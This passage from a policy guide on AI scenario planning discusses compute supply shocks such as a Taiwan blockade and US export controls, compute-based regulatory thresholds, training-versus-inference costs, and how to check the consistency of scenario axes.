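Judging by the growth rates given earlier, better software and smaller models may also let existing chips run about 1.8 times as many AI agents each year as the year before. Some of that gain probably came from features of newer chips, and the rest might not keep up with demand. A hospital would therefore be more likely to face higher prices and a waiting list for the best models than to lose its booking assistant.

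If progress depends only on compute, time horizons stop lengthening soon after research compute stops growing. If it also depends on AI labour, the earlier illustration implies that time horizons keep doubling, but about every eight months instead of every 3.6. A leading developer could reduce the slowdown by moving chips from serving customers to research, since a single frontier training run uses only a small share of the world's chips.

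### Export controls and China's own chips

Governments can also disrupt supply on purpose. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting American chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

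In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, including compute they rent abroad.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **China may rent compute from American cloud companies** | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Strict controls on chips and renting** | 17 times | 5 times |

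Strict controls therefore make a large difference only if Chinese production stays weak. Epoch AI's research on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, suggests it will stay weak. Huawei will produce chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and with only Chinese-made HBM its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. China will probably not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

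Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment and used chip sales to infer which chips it probably held. They estimated its compute at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

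A change in American policy could quickly change this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Scenarios that end in 2030 mostly cover the period of delay, but a set that runs to 2040 should include one in which China makes its own advanced chips.

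### Who gains from each disruption

A disruption can leave a country worse off and still improve its position against a rival. These entries are judgements.

| Disruption | Relative winners | Relative losers |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow grids in the US and Europe** | Countries with spare power that can also buy chips | Developers without their own power supply |
| **Blockade of Taiwan** | Companies that already own many chips, and other chipmakers such as Samsung and Intel | New developers, and countries that rent most of their compute |
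| **Loss of Korean memory** | Micron, the American memory maker, and its customers | Nearly every other maker of AI chips |
| **Stricter US export controls** | American developers at first, Chinese chipmakers later | Chinese developers |

Yew and Wen think China's advantage in electricity could help it narrow the gap with the US (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026), but it needs more chips to make full use of that power. A branch in which the American grid expands slowly and export controls are loose would therefore help China far more than one in which only the grid is slow.

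A blockade of Taiwan would probably do less for China's position in AI than writers often assume. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. On current trends, the world will have around 125 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027. Even if Huawei tripled its 2026 output during a year without new Nvidia chips, it would add fewer than 3 million. The American lead would stop growing but barely shrink, and China's economy would suffer more than America's. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories could change the balance much more, because rebuilding them would take years.

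### Does the rest of Open Frontier follow?

In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, export controls and a conflict in East Asia cause a compute shortage, but GO-Science doesn't specify the kind of conflict, how long it lasts or how many chips are lost. The scenario's other outcomes are very different from what a large chip shock would normally produce.

The least convincing part of the scenario is the open competition at the frontier, which earns the maximum score for distribution. GO-Science argues in an annex that slower progress may let open-weight models catch up. This is reasonable, because followers can copy old methods while the leaders are stuck. But a shortage also makes existing chips more valuable, and a few large companies own most of them. A European newcomer would struggle to train a frontier model when nobody could buy new hardware. The leading developers' valuations might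 rise instead of falling as they do in the story.

The scenario also needs to explain more fully how China's systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, and how other countries come to depend on its infrastructure. Chinese developers could give away good models without many chips, but running them for much of the world would take far more hardware than Huawei can make. If the conflict were a war over Taiwan, China would probably also face sanctions and a deep recession.

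The moderate level of adoption is easier to accept, because the open-weight models need less compute and software gains could get more out of the existing chips for a year or two. The high level of misuse follows from the spread of open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove, and would be plausible even without a conflict. Low international cooperation partly causes the shortage.

The economy in Open Frontier is the clearest sign that GO-Science has a limited conflict in mind. The scenario has considerable productivity gains and economic growth, whereas Bloomberg estimates that a war over Taiwan would cut British GDP by 6.1% in its first year. The scenario works best if the disruption consists of stricter export controls and a blockade of a few weeks, and if open-weight models are already close to the frontier when it begins. A department that wants to prepare for a Taiwan war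 should write a separate branch.

### Writing the branch

The date of the shock determines how many chips are already running and how many factories exist outside Taiwan. Its length determines how far compute falls behind, so a writer should state separately how long the blockade lasts and how long the restart takes. Length also matters in an energy shock, and the IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026) treats the duration of this year's shock as decisive.

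A branch might begin on 1 April 2028, when the Chinese coast guard starts inspecting all cargo to and from Taiwan. Within two weeks, most shipping companies stay away. The world has about three times as much AI compute as at the end of 2026, and data centres keep installing chips until August because those chips have already arrived. The blockade ends in November, but TSMC takes until the following spring to return to its earlier output. Cloud companies honour their long-term contracts and double the price for everyone else. A British hospital group with no reserved capacity moves its booking service to a smaller model and, for a year, stops using AI to summarise patient records.

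The signposts should match the disruption:

1. **Power:** the wait for turbines or grid connections gets longer two years in a row, and companies report chips in storage because the buildings have no electricity.
2. **Taiwan:** China announces customs inspections around the island, insurers raise their rates sharply for ships that call there, or large buyers start to stockpile chips.
3. **Export controls:** the United States stops granting licences for H200s, or Chinese memory makers produce enough HBM for several million AI chips a year.

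The first and third signs would usually give a department months to respond. Bloomberg warns that an attack on Taiwan could come with little notice, and chip inventories would last only weeks, so the hospital group should reserve capacity and test its smaller model before any of the signs appear.

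## Checking which other axes can still vary freely

After writing its technical branches, a team still has to decide which outcomes are possible in each branch on the scenario set's other axes, such as ownership, regulation and jobs. This depends largely on compute intensity, the amount of compute a paradigm needs to reach the frontier or to run frontier models. If frontier AI takes a $200 billion data centre, few organisations can build it and regulators can easily locate those that do. If it takes a few office computers, many more organisations can build it and regulators will find them harder to locate.

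### Why compute gives regulators a hold

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments can control compute more easily than any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. In 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with only one or two companies at several steps.

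Algorithms have almost none of these properties. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Control over compute works better for training than for use. A regulator who finds a data centre still doesn't know which models it runs, and requiring the owner to report this raises privacy problems. Running one copy of a finished model takes relatively little compute, and thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that make it up. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that rules on use alone could not prevent the worst harms and that governments also need to oversee development.

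### Where the thresholds stand

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but has revoked the order that set it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither threshold covers inference compute.

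The EU figure dates from 2023, and many people want to change it. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their companies, and the Commission can revise it without new legislation (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April the Commission had still not committed to updating it, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

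More models will exceed any fixed threshold as compute grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

| Epoch AI's projection | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
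|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservative** | $30 billion | 61 | 3 |
| **Median** | $200 billion | 235 | 11 |
| **Aggressive** | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 |

The last column shows what would happen if the threshold moved with the frontier. A regulator that covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would have about 11 new ones to check in 2030, a manageable number. But models as capable as those that worry governments today would escape oversight. The projection also counts each training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are a single entry. If more progress comes from this kind of later training, regulators could face many more distinct models than the table shows.

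### What it costs to train and run a model

Compute intensity has two parts, the cost of training a model and the cost of using it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough formula for the compute a model needs over its lifetime. Leaving out post-training, it is:

total compute ≈ N × D + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters in the model, D the number of tokens it is trained on, d the number of questions people ask it, and I the number of tokens it produces per answer. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord uses N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. The formula drops constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

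The table assumes a billion questions. In the compute-heavy inference case, each answer is 100 times as long. In the compute-light case, a new method cuts the compute for both training and inference to a hundredth.

| Case | Training (FLOP) | One question (FLOP) | A billion questions (FLOP) | Training's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Costly training, cheap use** | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 91% |
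| **Costly inference** | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 9% |
| **Compute-light method** | 10²³ | 10¹³ | 10²² | 91% |

The last column is also the share of the compute people save by downloading or stealing a finished model instead of training their own.

### Costly training, cheap use

If training a frontier model is expensive and running it is cheap, only a few developers can afford to build one. Each additional customer adds little to their costs, so they have a strong incentive to sign up as many as possible. This tends to leave an industry with a handful of companies.

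Even if few developers can afford to train frontier models, open-weight models can spread widely because people who download them avoid the cost of training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was expensive to train, but anyone with suitable hardware could run it for free. A scenario can therefore have very few developers and many people running frontier models on their own machines. That depends on whether the developers release their weights and how well they protect them from theft.

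Regulators can control training fairly well because they need to watch only a few companies and very large sites. They have much less control once a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall the weights. They may also have little time to act between the end of training and widespread use. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the chips used to train a model can run millions of copies of it as soon as training ends.

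### Costly inference

A model can also become more capable by using more compute for each answer, as reasoning models do. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing this with extra training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, even though its training compute is well under the EU threshold. The rule is crude because extra inference helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, and many techniques eventually stop helping.

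Ord expects costly inference to leave more room for small developers, because large ones lose some of their advantage from spreading training costs over many customers. This is plausible for the companies that build models, but small developers would have to rent many chips, so cloud companies might gain the power that large developers lost. Access also becomes less equal. OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version of its model that used the most inference compute, whereas customers had previously paid similar prices for similar quality. A scenario set should therefore separate who builds frontier models from who can afford to use them.

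Open weights help both honest users and criminals much less in this case, because a free download saves only 9% of the compute in the example above. For the same reason, stolen weights are worth less to the thief.

Extra inference has a mixed effect on regulation. Training thresholds miss the capability it adds, and companies can spread inference over many sites, so watching only the largest data centres no longer works. But anyone using a powerful model on a large scale needs many chips, and a cloud company would notice such a customer, though it might easily miss someone with a single dangerous question. Even with 100,000 times the usual inference, one question would take only 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips could do that in under two hours at full speed, if the model can split the work into parallel attempts.

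Ord considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would restore some control but would cover many more models and make the rule harder to apply.

Costly inference also changes what is possible on the jobs axis. Each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to run, so the first AI that matches a skilled employee might cost more than the employee. AI could then be highly capable for some years while causing few job losses.

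Developers may be able to bring the cost of running a model back down by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeating the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017. After 40 days, its network had an estimated rating of 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 when it searched possible moves. Something similar might work for language models, although Ord is unsure how far it would go. The heavy inference would then happen inside a few companies during training, and outsiders might not know how capable the best models had become. Ord reads the EU AI Act as requiring oversight only after deployment, but Ansari cites an analysis that finds that it also covers most internal use.

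### A compute-light method

A method that needs far less compute may not let small teams catch up with large companies, though scenario writers tend to assume it will. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Greater efficiency has an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get better performance from the same budget. For example, the cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, but companies that could spend millions of dollars used the same improvements to train much better models.

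Suppose a university has 10²³ FLOP for training and a leading company has 10²⁷. A published method makes training 100 times as efficient, so the university can now match what used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company can match what used to take 10²⁹. The university has gained a powerful model, but the company's lead is still 10,000-fold. If extra compute stopped helping beyond the old 10²⁷ level, the company would gain nothing from the new method and its lead would shrink to 100-fold.

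A writer therefore has to decide whether the new method keeps improving with scale and whether its inventor publishes it. Concentration could even rise if one company found the method and kept it secret.

In this case, open-weight models can run on ordinary equipment, but capability can also spread without them. Once the method is public, many people can train their own models, so frontier capability from a few years earlier would be widely available even if every large company kept its weights closed.

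Regulators would lose most of their control, because a dangerous model trained with 10²³ FLOP would be far below the EU threshold and would not need a large data centre. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing the largest users of compute would still help with the most severe risks, "at least for a time", because those users usually reach new capabilities first. Governments could prepare defences before others catch up.

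The image-recognition figures that Pilz and colleagues cite give a rough estimate of that interval. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, and the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years. Together these trends cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year, so someone with a thousandth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in 5.4 years. If a published method suddenly made training 100 times as efficient, the wait would fall to 1.8 years. The rates may differ for language models, but a government would clearly have much less time after such a publication.

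### How to do a consistency check

A team can run the kind of consistency check that the Government Office for Science used for its 2023 set in five steps.

1. Write two or three outcomes for each axis, precise enough that people could agree whether one had occurred.
2. Take every outcome and compare it with every outcome on the other axes.
3. Strike out a pair if the two could not both be true by the end date, and write down why.
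4. Drop every combination that contains a struck pair.
5. Choose a few contrasting combinations from those that remain.

With five two-ended axes, striking out one pair of ends from different axes removes a quarter of all combinations, or 8 of the 32. Four strikes can leave only 13, the number that remained in the 2023 set. This happens, for instance, if the axes are arranged in a row and no two neighbouring axes can both be at their high end. Four hasty judgements can therefore remove more than half of a team's possible scenarios.

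### Where to put compute

The check cannot separate factors that share an axis. The 2023 access axis, for example, tied ownership to compute requirements and chip supply. GO-Science moved the latter two constraints to the capability axis in its 2026 set because they have a "more direct correlation" with it. The lowest capability score now means that constraints slow progress.

| Set | Futures that the axes cannot represent |
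|---|---|
| **2023, compute with ownership** | One company owns a method that needs little compute. Chips are plentiful, but a few companies still own the best models. |
| **2026, compute with capability** | Models improve very fast although chips are scarce. Chips are plentiful, but the method stalls. |

Some of the stories include details that their axes don't cover. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, from the 2023 set, technology companies control narrow systems that need less compute, a mixture that has no score on the access axis. In Augmented Growth, from the 2026 set, compute is scarce although capability continues to rise. Writers can always add such details, but only to combinations that have already passed the check.

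Correlation is a weak reason for putting two factors on one axis, since the cases where they diverge are often the ones a planner would miss. Elsewhere in the same revision, GO-Science split labour displacement from adoption, although the two are clearly linked, so that readers would not confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. GO-Science also says in its glossary that axes should be independent of each other. The same reasoning supports a separate axis for compute intensity. The added work would be moderate, as adding an axis with three outcomes to the five axes of 2023 would raise the number of combinations from 32 to 96 and the number of pairs of outcomes from 40 to 70.

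The 2026 move was also incomplete. Compute supply and algorithmic efficiency are now under capability, but capital and the price of using AI are under distribution, and disruption to supply chains is under global cooperation. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore change three scores at once. A team using these axes should first decide what happens to chips, then set all three scores to match.

### Links that point both ways

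Both British sets include tables showing how each axis relates to the others. In 2023, the experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because they expected such capability to require a lot of data and compute. GO-Science repeated the argument in 2026. The argument is sound if training does require those resources, but much weaker if a method that uses little compute produces the capability. So the link between two axes can depend on a technical assumption that neither axis includes.

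Other links in the 2026 tables have opposing effects. High hardware costs may concentrate development in a few rich companies, but if constraints are severe enough to stall progress, open-weight developers may catch up. Both can happen in the same scenario, one after the other, so the scenario's end date determines which effect readers see. A shortage that starts in 2027 might first put small developers out of business and then, by 2030, let the survivors match a leader that has stopped improving.

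Open-weight developers can also catch up without a slowdown. GO-Science notes that their lag had shrunk to around three months while progress was fast. Very capable AI could start an arms race or frighten governments into cooperating. Open-weight models encourage wide adoption, but adoption could also be high in a market with two suppliers. None of these links is strong enough to rule out any pair of outcomes, so a team should keep both possibilities and say what would decide between them.

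The 2023 set shows why this check is worthwhile. Unpredictable Advanced AI had the maximum score for both capability and open access, although the experts thought the two did not usually go together. AI Disappoints had the minimum score for both, although the experts had linked low capability with open access. The office would have lost two of the five published scenarios if it had treated these links as rules.

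In the 2026 set, GO-Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, which scores 5 for capability but 2 for distribution. No scenario with a capability score of 3 or more now scores above 3 for distribution. The set therefore no longer covers a future in which very capable AI is available to nearly everyone, though a published method that needs little compute might well lead to one.

### A small matrix

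This example checks the three compute cases against who develops frontier AI and whether governments can enforce rules on it by 2030. Development is concentrated if at most five developers can train a frontier model, and dispersed if more than 20 independent ones can. Rules are enforceable if regulators can usually find and stop anyone who builds or runs a dangerous model illegally. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations and 16 pairs of values from different axes.

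| | Concentrated, enforceable | Concentrated, unenforceable | Dispersed, enforceable | Dispersed, unenforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Costly training, cheap use** | Inspectors check a few developers before release | Weights leak, and criminals run copies | Struck out | Struck out |
| **Costly inference** | A few large companies build the models and report heavy users | The leading companies hide heavy use from regulators | Many developers rent chips from cloud companies that must check their customers | Developers use their own chips in many countries |
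| **Compute-light method** | One company keeps the method secret but accepts inspection | One company hides the method from everyone, including regulators | Struck out | Anyone with modest equipment can build a frontier model |

Costly training and dispersed development cannot occur together in this period. In Epoch AI's median projection, a training cluster costs $200 billion. Twenty would cost $4 trillion, about four years of the world's current spending on AI chips and data centres, and developers also need much of that money to serve customers. Ruling out this pair removes two combinations.

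The remaining conflict involves all three factors. If a compute-light method is public and more than 20 developers use it, regulators have no practical way to find everyone who builds a dangerous model. But enforceable rules are compatible with a compute-light method if a single known company has it, and with dispersed development if everyone has to rent chips from the same few cloud companies. Checking only pairs would therefore either miss the conflict or rule out combinations that are possible. After the pairwise check, the team should read each surviving combination as a whole, which in this case removes one more and leaves nine.

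These strikes depend on the definitions. If dispersal meant that many people could run a frontier model, rather than train one, it would be compatible with costly training, because developers could release the weights openly. Other kinds of rule might also be enforceable under the compute-light method. For example, a government could still require hospitals to use approved models, because inspectors would know where to check.

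### The danger of striking out too much

A stricter team might also strike out four pairs that merely seem unlikely: costly training with unenforceable rules, costly inference with enforceable rules, and a compute-light method with either concentrated development or enforceable rules. That would leave four combinations instead of nine, and nobody could enforce the rules in three of them. Regulation would then seem to work only if training stays costly, because the team had struck out the other pairs with enforceable rules.

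The lost combinations include some that planners most need. If one company kept a cheap new method secret, hospitals could end up depending on that company, which would need no large data centre and could quickly undercut its rivals. A health department might miss this possibility if it assumed that a cheap method would give it a wide choice of suppliers.

Before the team strikes out a pair of outcomes, someone should spend ten minutes trying to write a short story in which both happen. If the story needs several unlikely events, the team can leave the pair out of its final choice but should keep it on the list. A historical example is even better than a story. Llama 3.1 405B was costly to train and has open weights, so no team should strike out that pair.

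Policy can also break a link between axes. Governments could pay for computing centres that universities and small companies share, or build a frontier model together. Sastry and colleagues discuss both as ways to change who gets compute. Governments could also require cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of inference, and the EU could extend its rules to models that rely on long reasoning. Each of these policies would make more likely a combination that looks implausible under present rules.

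This is a problem for sets like the British ones, which leave out new action by the UK government. A pair that only such action could produce doesn't belong in the stories, but deleting it would hide an outcome a department might want. The team should mark it "needs policy" instead. Officials can then treat it as a goal and work backwards to the steps that would achieve it, which GO-Science calls backcasting.

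A team with several technical branches should repeat the check for each, because an option correctly ruled out in one branch may be possible in another. For instance, if investment collapses, 20 developers could hardly afford costly training runs. If a method that needs little compute appears in 2028, all 20 might have frontier models by 2030, and a rule based on 10²⁵ FLOP would cover none of them.
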